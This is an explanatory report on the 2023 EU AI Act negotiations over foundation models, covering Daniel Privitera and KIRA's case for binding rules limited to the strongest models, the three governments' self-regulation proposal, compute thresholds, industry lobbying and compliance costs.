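# Daniel Privitera and KIRA's case for binding rules on foundation models in the EU AI Act

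## What was in dispute in November 2023, and who are Privitera and KIRA?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and by autumn 2023 the European Parliament and member state governments were negotiating its final text. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected to draft rules that would have placed binding duties on the providers of foundation models, the large AI models on which many other products run. The three governments wanted these companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Daniel Privitera, the head of the small Berlin think tank KIRA, argued publicly for binding rules, with the strict ones limited to the strongest models.

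### Foundation models and the early drafts

A provider trains a foundation model on a very large and mixed body of data, and other companies then adapt it to their own purposes. OpenAI's GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT in 2023, is an example. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term, and the European Parliament used it in its version of the AI Act in June 2023. In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Jascha Bareis quotes the Parliament's definition of a foundation model as an "AI system model" trained "on broad data at scale", designed "for generality of output", and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks".

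The Council of the EU, in which the national governments sit, distinguished foundation models from general-purpose AI systems. Kohn and van Neerven (2023) explain in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* that a general-purpose AI system is a product with a user interface, which may contain a foundation model along with ordinary software. By this definition, GPT-4 is a foundation model and ChatGPT is a general-purpose AI system. The distinction became important in November because the three governments accepted rules for the systems but rejected them for the models.

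The European Commission's original bill, the *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), had no category for foundation models. It addressed the risks of "specific uses of AI" and sorted those uses into four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. That works for a program that ranks job applicants, because a regulator can assign a level to its one use. A foundation model has no level until somebody builds something with it, and the same model might be used in cancer-detection software, a writing aid for schools or a credit check. If the law applies only at the point of use, the duties fall on the downstream company, which builds its own product on someone else's model. That company did not choose the training data and may have no way to examine it.

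Under Slovenia's presidency, the Council's draft left general-purpose AI outside the law unless someone sold or used it for a purpose the law covered. France's presidency added some duties for general-purpose AI that could be used in high-risk systems, and the Czech presidency then proposed applying all the high-risk duties to it. The position governments agreed in late 2022, just after the launch of ChatGPT, applied some of those requirements and left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later, according to *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of large technology companies.

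Parliament took a different approach in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, before sending the file back to committee for negotiation, as the minutes in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) show. A new Article 28b put duties on every provider of a foundation model, however the model was used. Providers would have to describe to the authorities the foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of generative models, such as those behind ChatGPT, would also have to disclose that a machine had produced the content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

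### How a trilogue works

An EU law of this type passes only if the Parliament and the Council adopt an identical text. They usually agree on one in trilogues, which are informal, closed meetings of representatives of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, but Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, reports 973 of them during the 2019–2024 parliamentary term.

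The rapporteur, the member of Parliament responsible for the bill, leads Parliament's team. The AI Act had two rapporteurs. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency, which was Spain in late 2023, negotiates for the governments. Staff of the three institutions usually handle the technical points, and the politicians bargain over the contested ones. Everyone works from a table with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the compromise text so far. Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing what the negotiators discuss, so most of what outsiders know about the AI Act talks comes from leaks, interviews and requests for documents.

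Each institution must then formally approve the result, as the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* sets out. Spain could not ignore France, Germany and Italy when it negotiated with Parliament, because enough governments had to vote for the text afterwards.

### From apparent agreement to deadlock

After the political trilogue of 24 October 2023, a deal on foundation models seemed near. The negotiators had moved towards a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful, and Parliament had given up its demand for a single set of rules. On 5 November the Spanish presidency presented a draft that would require every provider to document its model's performance and limits and prove that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in a public EU database, assess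 their systemic risks and meet auditing requirements. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the top tier then under discussion, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

The Council and Parliament still disagreed about where to draw the line between the tiers. The Council wanted the Commission to define it within 18 months of the law's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the law itself.

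On 9 November, delegates in a Council working group on telecommunications spoke against any rules for foundation models. Germany, France and Italy were the most important objectors. Talks with Parliament deadlocked on Friday 10 November, when Parliament's representatives ended a meeting about two hours early because they saw nothing left to discuss. (Kohn and van Neerven merge the two meetings and date both to the 9th.) A few days later, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that as he left the room he would have given the law "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing.

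France, Germany and Italy circulated their alternative in a joint paper on Saturday 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The next day, the Commission presented a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. It also replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term used in the final law. Providers would document their models on standard sheets and have additional monitoring duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission proposed to identify such models at first by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The compromise included non-binding codes of practice and no mention of sanctions.

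Negotiators discussed this compromise on 21 November without agreeing. Another technical meeting on 27 November made no progress on foundation models either, as Agence Europe's *AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported. The next day, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government to warn against dropping the rules. The final trilogue was due on 6 December. Talks could continue after that, but not for long, because Belgium would take over the presidency in January and Europeans would elect a new Parliament in June 2024. Kohn and van Neerven put the practical deadline for a deal at around February.

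### What the three governments proposed

The joint paper, Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), rests on the idea of "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was the model card, a document that explains how a model works, what it can do and where its limits lie. Each provider would have to publish one for each foundation model. The governments listed the kind of content they had in mind:

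- the number of parameters, the internal values that a model learns in training
- the intended use and possible limitations
- results of studies on bias
- red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find security weaknesses

An AI governance body could help write guidelines and check how providers applied the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a provider that broke the code, and the authority should make suspected violations public. No sanctions would apply at first. If providers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and did not correct the fault, the EU could create a system of sanctions after further analysis and an impact assessment. The governments did not say how long the observation period would last.

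Bareis asked how a rule can be mandatory if nobody can enforce it. He also claimed that the plan contained no external check. That goes too far, since a public body that reads model cards and names suspected offenders is a check of a sort. But even that check was optional, because the text used the word "could". A provider that published a model card with little detail and ignored complaints would have risked its reputation and, some years later, perhaps a fine under rules that did not yet exist.

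The governments mainly argued that the AI Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as ...", and that the risks lie in the applications. They therefore supported rules for general-purpose AI systems. They also objected to writing "un-tested norms" for foundation models into law and wanted to spare companies administrative burdens that would hold back innovation in Europe. They argued that European companies had to be able to emerge and carry European values into the global competition over AI.

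The first of these reasons depends on whether a downstream company can deal with a model's faults once it has chosen an application. Bareis thought it could not, because a security gap or bias in the model can spread into every product built on it. Bareis also thought the proposal would shift the costs of compliance and liability to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies. As for competitiveness, the strict duties in the tiered draft would have fallen mainly on the leading providers, most of them outside Europe. A burden on European start-ups was therefore at most an objection to the lower tier or to the threshold between the tiers.

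The governments rejected a "two-tier approach" in a single sentence that gave no reason. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, which drew on a Reuters report, gives one: customers might trust smaller European providers less if the rules bound only the large ones.

### Lobbying by European and American companies

Mistral, a French start-up launched in May 2023, and the German company Aleph Alpha were both developing foundation models and feared that heavy regulation would put them at a disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors. France and Germany made the same argument in the negotiations, and the IAPP report names Mistral as an example.

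The public evidence is fairly direct for Mistral. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs and a co-founding adviser of the company, wrote that the planned rules were "counterproductive" and would in effect prevent European language models from emerging. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs and liability risks. The evidence is thinner for Aleph Alpha. Both Bareis and Kohn and van Neerven write that the governments acted under pressure from national AI companies, but cite no specific meeting with Aleph Alpha or letter from it. Corporate Europe Observatory relied on one unnamed source when it stated that Germany increasingly backed the French position.

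Lobbying by American companies is better documented. In its review of 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside groups. Industry and trade associations had 84, civil society organisations twelve, and academics or research institutes one. Google had ten. The group also obtained position papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states, and a 134-page document in which Meta copied the four-column layout used in the trilogue and filled the last column with its own wording.

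Minutes of a meeting in March 2023 record that Microsoft wanted regulation to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". The three governments used nearly the same wording eight months later. This is weak evidence of influence, because the Commission had built its original bill on uses long before that meeting. The American companies also wanted different things. Microsoft argued on 13 October for rules that covered only the most capable models, which amounts to keeping the top tier and dropping the lower one. A few days later, Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models. The documents establish that these companies had frequent access and pressed for lighter duties, but not that this pressure caused the reversal in Paris and Berlin. Corporate Europe Observatory, which presents the outcome as a success for the industry, is a party to the argument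 over whether it did.

### Daniel Privitera and KIRA

Visser interviewed Privitera for the news service Table.Media on 24 November 2023, during the deadlock (*AI Act*, 2023). Privitera argued that Europe would harm itself if it let developers in the United States write their own rules. The interview introduced him as a PhD candidate at the University of Oxford and the founder and executive director of KIRA. According to his AIDAQ speaker profile, *Daniel Privitera*, he later became a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report.

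KIRA stands for Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen, the Center for AI Risks and Impacts. It is a non-profit company that began work in 2023. In its first entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2024), KIRA described itself as a think tank that studies the effects of advanced AI on society and helps politicians and the public understand the technology. It said it uses research, public outreach and workshops to work toward a future in which advanced AI systems are useful, safe and fair.

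That entry dates from 2 January 2024, after the trilogue had ended. It does not mention the AI Act, and it contains no financial figures because KIRA had not yet completed a financial year. KIRA added the Act in April 2024, when it reported that it had worked for binding rules on general-purpose AI models and systems, including transparency and evaluation duties. The register entry on this lobbying is therefore KIRA's own account, written afterwards. By June 2026 KIRA also reported lobbying for a German AI Security Institute and more computing capacity in Germany, so its agenda is wider than regulation.

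The financial figures for 2023 come from the April 2024 version of the Lobbyregister, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from the December 2025 and June 2026 versions. The register gives amounts in €10,000 bands, which the table rounds. KIRA only has to name donors who gave more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the year's total.

| | March–December 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | €70,000–80,000 | €140,000–150,000 | €170,000–180,000 |
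| Spending on lobbying | €20,000–30,000 | €40,000–50,000 | €110,000–120,000 |
| Full-time posts in lobbying | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.25 |
| GTR Foundation | €30,000–40,000 | €30,000–40,000 | €110,000–120,000 |
| Reinhard Wiesemann | €10,000–20,000 | €50,000–60,000 | €30,000–40,000 |
| Joel Richard | not listed | €40,000–50,000 | not listed |
| Mercator Stiftung | not listed | not listed | €10,000–20,000 |

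KIRA reported no public grants above €10,000 in any of these years, and no AI company appears among its named donors. It has come to depend heavily on one donor, the GTR Foundation, which supplied roughly two thirds of its donations in 2025. KIRA spent at most €30,000 on lobbying in 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory puts the technology sector's budget for lobbying in Brussels on all subjects at €113 million a year.

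## What rules did Privitera ask for, and why only for the strongest models?

Privitera's position appears in an autumn 2023 TIME essay, the Table.Media interview, and KIRA's entries in the German lobby register. He wanted companies that build powerful models to have legal duties, but the measures in the essay were stricter than those KIRA later registered.

### The essay, the interview and the register entry

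Privitera wrote the TIME essay with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. It came out shortly before Britain's November 2023 AI Safety Summit. The AI Act talks had not yet deadlocked, so the essay was not a reply to France, Germany and Italy. Privitera and Bengio argued that AI progress, safety and democratic participation are compatible, but that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough to secure them. They supported measures including compute monitoring, licensing and external red-teaming.

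Compute monitoring lets an authority see who is doing very large training runs. A licensing system requires a company to get official permission before it goes ahead. External red-teaming brings in outside testers, so the public does not have to rely on the company's own tests.

Bengio (2024) later argued for law over voluntary promises in a Fortune article supporting a Californian AI safety bill. He wrote that companies should not "grade their own homework" and that legal commitments would "level the competitive playing field". A company that tests carefully may lose time and money to a rival that skips testing, unless the law requires both to test.

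By the time Privitera spoke to Table.Media on 24 November, the three governments had proposed mandatory self-regulation. The headline quotes him as saying, "We should limit strict rules to the strongest AI models". He also claimed that Europe would harm itself by letting US developers write their own rules. That is only partly fair to the governments' plan, which left much to the companies but would have made model cards compulsory.

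In April 2024, KIRA described its demands for the AI Act in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages, *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens*, 2024). According to KIRA, the Act originally dealt only with narrow AI, such as driver assistance systems, and KIRA pushed for it to cover general-purpose AI too. It wanted binding duties, such as transparency and evaluation, to fall on the providers of these models and not only on their users. The December 2023 trilogue produced a text with such duties, and KIRA then urged the German government to approve it in the Council.

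These demands are milder than those in the essay. A company with transparency and evaluation duties must test its model and disclose information about it, but it does not need permission to release it, which a licensing authority could refuse. KIRA's entry mentions neither licences nor compute monitoring, and it leaves open whether outsiders should carry out the evaluations. KIRA may have asked for less in the AI Act because it thought it could not get more. It wrote the entry four months after the deal and may also have listed mainly the demands that the deal had met.

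The entry does not limit the duties to the strongest models either. It is consistent with the interview if KIRA wanted a tiered approach, with some duties for every provider and strict ones for a few.

### The reasoning for a narrow scope

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a detailed argument for concentrating on the most powerful models. Both were researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Their paper appeared after the trilogue, and the argument is theirs and not a record of Privitera's. It has four steps:

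1. More capable models can do more harm. Many abilities have good and bad uses, automated hacking among them. People also use a capable model more widely and rely on it more, so its failures matter more.
2. Capability tends to rise with training compute. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable.
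3. Compute is expensive. One Nvidia A100 chip, running at its full rated speed for a week, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the final law, would occupy about 1,000 chips for a year.
4. Strict duties that begin at a high level of compute therefore apply to the models with the greatest potential for harm, and to companies with the money to comply. Smaller developers stay outside.

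Bengio used the last step to defend the Californian bill, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

On 1 December 2023, five days before the final trilogue was due to begin, a research centre at Stanford University proposed what the two tiers could require (Stanford CRFM, 2023). It offered the proposal as a compromise between the negotiators, not as its ideal law. Every commercial provider would register its models and publish a report on matters such as data sources, compute, capabilities, limitations and known risks. The centre estimated what each of the report's 14 basic items would cost a provider beyond what most providers already did, excluding the cost of lawyers. It rated three items "some cost" (the data sources, the data summary, and the risks with their mitigations) and the other eleven "minimal cost".

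Providers in the upper tier would have further duties:

- red-team their models and report the results to the AI Office, the planned EU supervisor
- give independent auditors access to the models
- protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft
- report harmful incidents

The centre could not estimate the cost of this tier, but expected it to be small compared with the cost of building and running such models. That is plausible for the companies with the largest budgets, though it depends on where the tier begins, and the centre did not propose a numerical threshold.

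### Does the size of a model measure its risk?

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, attacked the tiered approach the day before Privitera's interview appeared. Its president, Ralf Wintergerst, called tiering a wrong turn because it goes by a model's size, which he said does not measure the risks of AI (Bitkom, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, 2023). He also argued that a provider cannot foresee or fully prevent the effects of applications that others build on its model. In a joint letter in October, Bitkom and its French counterpart, Numeum, had already rejected requirements on foundation models as such because they would depart from the Act's "risk-based approach", which ties duties to the context of use (Numeum and Bitkom, 2023).

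Google made the technical case in more detail in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). It argued that compute tracks capability only if the model's architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same, and in practice developers keep changing all three. Small models such as Mistral 7B performed surprisingly well for their size, and a developer can also train a small model to imitate a larger one. Google then imagined two models that use the same training compute but differ in safety, because one developer checks its data and tests for safety throughout and the other does neither.

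A later example supports part of this objection. The developers of ESM3, a model for designing proteins, used about 10²⁴ operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the final law. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still put it in the stricter category, because its abilities in protein design are state of the art. The example shows that a specialised model can be at the frontier of a sensitive field with far less compute than a leading chatbot, although being the best at protein design does not by itself make a model dangerous.

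Supporters of compute thresholds concede that compute measures risk poorly. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, and compute is an even less direct one. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous and that some trained with a lot may be harmless. They answer objections like Bitkom's by arguing that compute should serve only as an initial filter. Regulators should use it to choose which models to examine, then use tests of those models to determine which safety measures their providers must take.

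This answers Google's example of the two models. The filter would select both, and the evaluations would then show which developer had been careless. But the filter would miss a small but dangerous model. Heim and Koessler rely partly on other laws to deal with such models. A regulator could also have the power to add individual models to the strict tier, and the argument about ESM3 relies on that power.

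Compute has practical advantages as a filter. A company can estimate it before training begins, whereas capabilities can only be tested once a model exists. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure without learning trade secrets. A company that cuts compute to stay below the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, which partly serves the rule's purpose.

The filter argument supports the duties in KIRA's register entry better than it supports licensing. If a harmless model crosses the compute threshold, an evaluation duty makes its provider do some unnecessary testing, but a refused licence could keep the model off the market. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* says that compute should not define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. A licensing system of the kind Privitera and Bengio supported could use compute to decide who must apply, but it would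 need better evidence to decide who gets a licence.

The link between compute and capability has also weakened since 2023. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues point to models that become more capable by computing for longer when they answer a question, and to training on data produced by other models. They still recommend using compute, but only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Heim also co-authored this study, so it is not independent support for his earlier paper. Its recommendation is close to Privitera's phrase "the strongest AI models" because it defines the strict tier by comparison with other models, not by a fixed level of danger.

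A fixed compute threshold cannot single out the strongest models for long. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, in two years a threshold equal to today's largest training run will be a sixteenth of the largest run, and the strict tier will include many models that are no longer among the strongest.

### Can anyone measure "high-impact"?

DigitalEurope, a federation of digital industry associations, published its criticism on the same day as Bitkom. The two are not independent, since Bitkom's chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, signed DigitalEurope's *Joint statement* (2023). The signatories objected that nobody can measure whether a foundation model is "very capable" or "high-impact", and that such a category would soon be out of date. They wanted to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency. They also warned that a company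 with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put one AI product on the market, but that figure concerned the Act's rules for products and has little bearing on a strict tier for the largest models.

A week later, Stanford CRFM offered a partial answer, proposing that the upper tier depend on demonstrated impact on society. It listed measures that could stand in for impact: paying customers, applications built on the model, users of those applications, and queries to the model. Providers already know how many paying customers they have. To get some of the other figures, the EU could require companies that build high-risk systems to declare which foundation model they use.

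Google had objected to user numbers before Stanford published its list. Millions of people may use one model for trivial tasks while a few officials use another to make decisions in a critical sector. User numbers are known only after release, which is too late for any duty that should apply beforehand. Using them would also cover different models from those in Privitera's headline. A tier that depends on impact would exclude a very strong new model with few users but could include a mediocre model in a popular app.

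Tests of capability match Privitera's wording better, and Google conceded that they were the right basis if the law needed another tier. It compared them to crash tests, which examine the finished car rather than how it was made. But Google admitted that the field had few established tests, and it wanted voluntary codes to settle the details. So DigitalEurope was right that regulators had no agreed method in November 2023.

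They had a worked-out proposal two years later. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, released six studies by outside experts to inform the use of the Act. One of them answers DigitalEurope's objection almost directly. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest the following procedure:

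1. Run each model on a varied set of benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers. The worked example uses four, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming.
2. Combine the scores into one measure of capability. The weight of each benchmark comes from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of scores on which models differ most.
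3. Choose a reference model and use its result as the threshold. The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o.
4. Classify a model as having high-impact capabilities if it reaches the threshold. Models that do badly on individual benchmarks can skip the remaining tests.

The study tested this method on more than 30 models, so "high-impact" can be measured as capability. The method does not measure harm. A company might also make its model underperform on purpose to stay below the threshold, and the study proposes countermeasures for that.

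DigitalEurope's second complaint, that the concept is not future-proof, has held up better. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. GPT-4o, released in 2024, is no longer at the frontier. An authority therefore has to keep revising any definition of the strongest models, and companies will be less certain in advance whether it covers them.

### Clear criteria and the industry federations

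The German AI Association, which represents more than 400 companies, took a position between Bitkom's and KIRA's. In its statement of 30 November, it criticised a top tier for models with systemic risk because nobody had offered criteria that were "sufficiently unambiguous and future-proof" (German AI Association, 2023). It considered classifying models by compute impractical and inflexible. But it supported a defined list of minimum requirements for a defined group of model developers, because downstream companies need documentation to meet their own duties and manage their liability.

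The association thus accepted transparency duties for providers, which were part of what KIRA had registered, but rejected the strict top tier that Privitera wanted. Its members included both companies that developed models and companies that built products on them.

Its two conditions for a top tier are hard to meet together. A fixed compute threshold is unambiguous but quickly goes out of date. Giving an authority discretion lets it keep up with the technology, but companies cannot be sure how it will decide. Stanford CRFM preferred discretion and wanted the AI Office to set the threshold and change it quickly. The EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* later listed criteria for the Commission's decisions, among them the number of parameters, the training data, the compute and the types of input and output. Companies can see from the list what the Commission will consider, but not how much each criterion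 will count.

A workable answer to the association is to combine a numerical threshold, which lets most companies work out whether the rules apply to them, with a power to correct cases the threshold misclassifies. Heim and Koessler recommend something close to this, with regulators updating compute thresholds and adding other measures over time. The combination is clearer than discretion alone, but a company just below the threshold still can't be sure that regulators won't apply the rules to it.

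The BDI and MEDEF, the main industry federations of Germany and France, also rejected two-tier regulation of foundation models and general-purpose AI in a letter to the negotiators, Table.Media reported on 17 November. Resistance therefore extended well beyond AI developers and the digital sector.

Critics continued to dispute the thresholds after the Act became law. The think tank CERRE (2025) described relying on a single quantity as a significant shift from the Act's original technology-neutral approach. In *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, German industry now asks for revised thresholds for systemic risk, along with changes to other parts of the Act. Its request on thresholds is narrower than the federations' position in 2023, when they rejected tiers.

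## What did the experts' letter to the German government argue, and does the argument hold?

On 28 November 2023, a group of AI experts sent the German government an open letter urging it to accept rules for foundation models in the AI Act. According to Bareis in Verfassungsblog, they warned that without those rules, people would regard a weakened or failed Act as a "historic failure".

The Dutch technology magazine Computable described the group as international and named two of its members, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both Turing Award winners. It also quoted Wil van der Aalst, a professor in Aachen and chief scientist at the software company Celonis. Van der Aalst compared foundation models to the base of a pizza and feared that one model would dominate, as Google does in search with more than 90% of the market.

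Neither Bareis nor Computable names an organiser or mentions KIRA or Privitera, so their coverage doesn't show that either of the latter wrote, organised or signed the letter. Bengio had written the TIME essay with Privitera that autumn, but we can't infer from that who drafted the letter.

This letter is easy to confuse with another from the same week, dated 26 November, which also opposed self-regulation. Euronews (2023) reported that Atomium, a European non-profit concerned with science, media and democracy, had sent that other letter to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz.

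### The two arguments

The experts' first argument, as Computable reported it, concerns small and medium-sized companies:

1. These companies build applications on foundation models that others have made.
2. If a model is unsafe and the law exempts its provider, the companies that use it face the liability risks and extra compliance costs.
3. They cannot afford them.
4. Exempting foundation models would therefore seriously hold back innovation.

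The second argument concerns public safety:

1. Only the provider knows the model's training data, the design of its safeguards and its likely weaknesses.
2. Only the provider can therefore deal fully with the risks inherent in the model.
3. If nobody reduces these risks at the model, nobody will reduce them at all, which could endanger millions of people.
4. The law should therefore require providers to act.

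The last step also assumes that providers will not do enough voluntarily. At a Science Media Center Germany press briefing on 7 December, Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, said that a company that tires of self-regulation simply leaves, as Elon Musk's Twitter had done. Twitter left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023). Its exit shows that a voluntary code binds a company only for as long as the company wants to stay, but one case from social media does not show that AI developers would also leave.

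### An illustration with 1,000 companies

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 small companies build products on the same model, and the model sometimes reveals personal data it memorised in training. The provider would need 2,000 working hours to fix the fault and release a new version. Each company would then need two hours to test that version, or 2,000 hours between them, bringing the total to 4,000 hours.

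If the provider does nothing, each of the 1,000 companies has to find the fault and build a filter against it. At 20 hours each, that takes 20,000 hours, five times as much. If one company in ten gets the filter wrong, 100 products will still leak personal data.

The example depends on several assumptions:

- The fault affects every product. If it mattered in only 100 of them and the other companies knew they were safe, the filters would take 2,000 hours and be the cheaper solution.
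- The provider can correct the fault, and the correction reaches everyone. A company that runs its own downloaded copy would have to install the new version.
- The companies work separately. If one of them built a good filter and shared it, most of the repeated work would disappear.

The provider also has a weak incentive to act, because it would spend 2,000 hours on the correction while the much larger savings would go to its customers. A large customer could demand the correction in its contract, but a small one has little bargaining power. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, pointed out in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* that many of these companies rely on a handful of providers because they cannot afford to train general-purpose models.

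### What can a downstream company fix?

The claim that nobody will reduce a risk if the provider doesn't is too strong, because a downstream company can filter a model's answers, restrict what users may ask or have an employee check the results. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for rules on foundation models, accepted that application developers can reduce factual mistakes, but argued that a more accurate model would make all the products built on it more reliable, and that biased training data increases discrimination whatever the product developer does. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe’s imperative to shape a safe AI future* makes the more careful claim that rules for applications "cannot fully prevent potential harm" if the model has a flaw.

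The claim that only the provider knows the model's weaknesses is closer to the truth. Most small companies send questions to a model over the internet and receive answers. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared testing a model this way to questioning the doorman of a house instead of going inside. A tester who asks for bomb-making instructions and gets them has found a problem but cannot search the model systematically.

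But the law could change who has this knowledge. Hacker and Wachter wanted approved independent researchers to have access to models, just as the EU's Digital Services Act gives them access to large online platforms. Hacker added that the access would need limits to protect trade secrets.

The three governments could also have replied that their compulsory model cards would give downstream companies the information they needed. The Future of Life Institute objected that Google researchers had introduced model cards in 2019 and that many companies already used them. It also noted that the cards contain the developer's own assessment, which no outsider has to verify. Even if a card is honest and complete, a company that learns of a fault cannot retrain a model it can access only over the internet.

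### Can a provider foresee the risks?

One objection to the letter's second argument is Bitkom's point that a provider cannot foresee what others will build. Schwartmann (2023) listed a similar argument in a presentation on the dispute, that nobody can train a foundation model in a way that rules out violations of the law.

Both statements are true, but they are arguments against requiring providers to guarantee harmless results, whereas the European Parliament's draft would have required them to deal with foreseeable risks. A provider can discover that its model reveals personal data or writes malicious software without knowing every future product that will use it.

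Wachter found arguments like Bitkom's strange for another reason. She said that a technology with so many uses that nobody can estimate its risks should count as high-risk by definition. That conclusion is too broad, because a technology can have many uses that are nearly all harmless. But uncertainty about a model's uses is a poor reason to exempt it from testing.

Opponents of model rules also compared general-purpose AI to a hammer, whose maker cannot stop a buyer from hitting someone. The Future of Life Institute instead compared it to guns, since restrictions on making and selling guns can reduce deaths whoever pulls the trigger. The hammer comparison also leaves out defects. A hammer's manufacturer is responsible if the head flies off in normal use, and a buyer can inspect a hammer far more easily than a model.

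### Which duties belong where?

Bitkom's objection does show that the provider cannot fulfil some duties. A provider may measure how often its model makes mistakes in medical texts, but it cannot decide whether that error rate is acceptable in a particular hospital. The hospital's supplier knows who will read the text and what happens if it is wrong.

Wachter wanted duties at both levels. She said that if lead pollutes a mountain spring, the authorities should clean up the spring, not just make every household install a filter. Hacker had proposed a similar division to the German parliament in May 2023, with minimum standards for models, stricter rules for high-risk applications and a duty to cooperate for companies along the value chain from the model to the final user. The European Parliament gave much the same reason for its own draft. Ashkar and Schroeder, in *Das Gesetz über künstliche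 Intelligenz der Europäischen Union*, quote it as saying that downstream providers lack control over the model and that the law should divide responsibility fairly.

The table applies this principle to four tasks. It gives each duty to the company that has the information and can act on it.

| Task | Provider of the model | Downstream company |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Check and document the training data | Check any data it adds |
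| Security and misuse | Test the model for weaknesses and correct its safeguards | Secure its own product and control who uses it |
| Accuracy | Measure performance and disclose known limits | Test whether the model is good enough for the intended use |
| Human oversight | Explain where the model is unreliable | Decide who checks the results, and when |

Responsibility is harder to divide when a downstream company retrains the model on its own data. The retraining may weaken the provider's safeguards, and the provider may never find out. The downstream company is then better placed to test for the damage, but it still needs the provider's documentation to know what to test.

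### What would the rules cost small companies?

DigitalEurope warned that one AI product could cost a small company over €300,000, citing a study that the think tank CEPS and two consultancies carried out for the European Commission.

In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS had already corrected another organisation's use of the same study. CEPS estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a new quality management system (internal procedures for designing, testing and documenting products), plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it. DigitalEurope's figure probably comes from this estimate. CEPS stressed that only providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system, and a company pays the full amount only if it does not have one yet.

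The European Commission had left this cost out of its impact assessment. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff thought including it would be "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already have such procedures. That may be true of a medical device manufacturer, but a young software company selling its first high-risk product is more likely to pay the full cost.

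Nobody knew how many companies that would be. CEPS assumed that 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk, while the European DIGITAL SME Alliance cited researchers who thought the share could be as high as 58% under the original definition.

Some companies might therefore face the cost DigitalEurope cites, but it is a weak argument for exempting foundation models. Even under the three governments' plan, a small company with a high-risk product would have needed a quality management system.

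For the same reason, the figure does not show that rules for providers would make compliance cheap for small companies. A company needs its own procedures no matter who built the model. Rules for providers could save it the extra work of investigating a model it knows little about, and would give it better evidence if a customer sued. The letter's first argument holds for these additional costs, but not for the whole burden of the Act.

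Providers might pass their own costs on to these companies. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the European Parliament's rules would cost a provider between 0.07% and 1.34% of the capital needed to build a model. The think tank deliberately assumed high costs, such as San Francisco salaries, five full-time staff for three months and a second external evaluation after the model failed the first.

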